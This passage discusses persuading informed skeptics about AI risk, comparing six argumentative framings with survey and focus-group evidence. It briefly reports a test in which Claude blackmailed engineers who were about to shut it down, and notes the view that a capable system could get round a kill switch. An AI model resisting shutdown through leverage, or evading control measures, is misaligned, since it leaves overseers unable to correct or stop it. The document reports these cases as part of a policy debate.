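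*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post by an AI safety researcher, gives two examples of skeptics who became more worried around the time Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed users with hostile replies. The psychologist Gary Marcus became more worried because companies were rushing to release language models, though he still doubted that the models were really intelligent. The podcaster Russ Roberts, who had been highly skeptical, seemed to the researcher to be mostly won over after a gentle interview about extinction. The researcher also describes arguing with a friend who had worked at DeepMind. Their first real exchange went badly. After the researcher tried to listen and stay calm, they found that they mainly disagreed about timing, because the friend thought dangerous AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came.

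None of these people said that a probability of doom changed their mind, though Constantin mentioned in a footnote that Hinton, Bengio and Russell take the risk seriously.

It would help if more skeptics said in advance what would change their minds. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher at Cambridge, partly does this in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), asking advocates to define their terms, stop treating all AI as language models, bring rigorous evidence, and start with the most likely harms. These requests are fair, but Salvaggio doesn't name a result that would make human-level AI seem plausible, so an advocate could satisfy all of them and still not know whether Salvaggio would reconsider. Salvaggio also called AI "hopelessly stupid", a judgement that looks much weaker now that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

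### Six framings compared

The framing most likely to change an informed skeptic's mind depends more on why they doubt than on how much they know, because each framing addresses a different reason for doubt. The pairings of reasons and framings below are judgements from the evidence so far, since nobody has tested the framings against one another on informed skeptics.

| Framing | Skeptic it might move | Skeptic it probably won't |
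|---|---|---|
| A probability of doom | Weighs odds against costs | Thinks such numbers are invented |
| A step-by-step scenario | Sees no way for AI to cause a catastrophe | Distrusts long chains of forecasts |
| A misuse example | Thinks of AI as a tool | Expects ordinary defences to cope |
| Expert consensus | Trusts those experts and has no firm view | Trusts other experts |
| A demonstrated incident | Calls the danger speculative | Blames poor security |
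| A policy worth having on either view | Doubts the risk but accepts cheap precautions | Distrusts the regulator |

**Citing a probability of doom** can backfire even with the public. The expert-opinion argument in the AI Impacts test cited experts who gave extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)", and it did worst. A reader suggested that the figure lowered people's estimates because their median was already 11%. Asking skeptics for their own number makes more sense than offering one, since several skeptics in the adversarial collaboration already took their own 1% estimates seriously.

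**A step-by-step scenario** provides the mechanism that critics of Tegmark's performance in Toronto wanted, and it lets a skeptic say which step they reject. But informed readers, like Cowen, distrust long chains of steps. After reading one of the passages in Field's experiment, an expert complained, "They extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints." Another saw only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Scenarios also remind people of films. Salvaggio thinks science fiction has made lawmakers too ready to believe in existential risk, while Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes the danger look like a superhero plot. A more vivid story won't reassure someone who already suspects advocates of reading too much science fiction.

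In the AI Impacts test, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people gaining catastrophic tools. Arguments about machines as a new kind of agent raised them less. With only 45 people per argument, this is weak evidence, but it fits what researchers have told interviewers. Seventeen of the 97 in Gates's study said they worried more about misuse than about misaligned AI. A skeptic who thinks of AI as a tool can accept the misuse argument without changing their mind about misalignment.

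Whether an appeal to expert consensus persuades people depends on which experts it cites. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a consultancy played scripts to focus groups, whose members turned a dial to show their reactions. Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. Machine learning researchers told Gates and Burns that they wanted to hear from people in their own field, and the skeptical superforecasters would have revised their estimates in response to other superforecasters. Citing Hinton to LeCun is pointless, because LeCun has spent decades in the same field and disagrees with him. Citing experts suits people who have no time to study the question and have to decide whom to believe, but most informed skeptics have already studied it.

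Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and reported a sizable persuasive effect, including among conservatives. But this was the second round of groups, and Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script, so it can't be sure that the incident caused the effect. Most participants had never heard of the incident, whereas informed skeptics know about it and may agree with Korman that it was a security failure.

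The details of an incident matter to informed skeptics. Deep Dish dismissed a well-known test in which Claude blackmailed engineers who were about to shut it down, because researchers had prompted it to play a part. That objection doesn't work against the Medicare breach, which nobody staged. An incident is also harder to explain away if both sides agreed beforehand what it would show. Of the six framings, citing incidents best matches the empirical evidence that technically informed skeptics say they want.

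**A policy worth having on either view.** Advocates can use this framing to seek support for a policy without trying to change anyone's estimate of the risk. In the first round of Engagious' groups, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures like these than "more regulation" in general.

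Some experts also see reason for concern about risks they consider overstated. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time.

It is hard to find policies worth having on either view. Engagious' list also included stronger export controls on chips, which Narayanan and Kapoor think achieve little. A kill switch would reassure a skeptic who believes people can always turn AI off, but not an advocate who thinks a capable system would find a way round it. Incident reporting is a much better candidate. Narayanan and Kapoor already want it, and an advocate can support it because it might reveal the first signs of misalignment.
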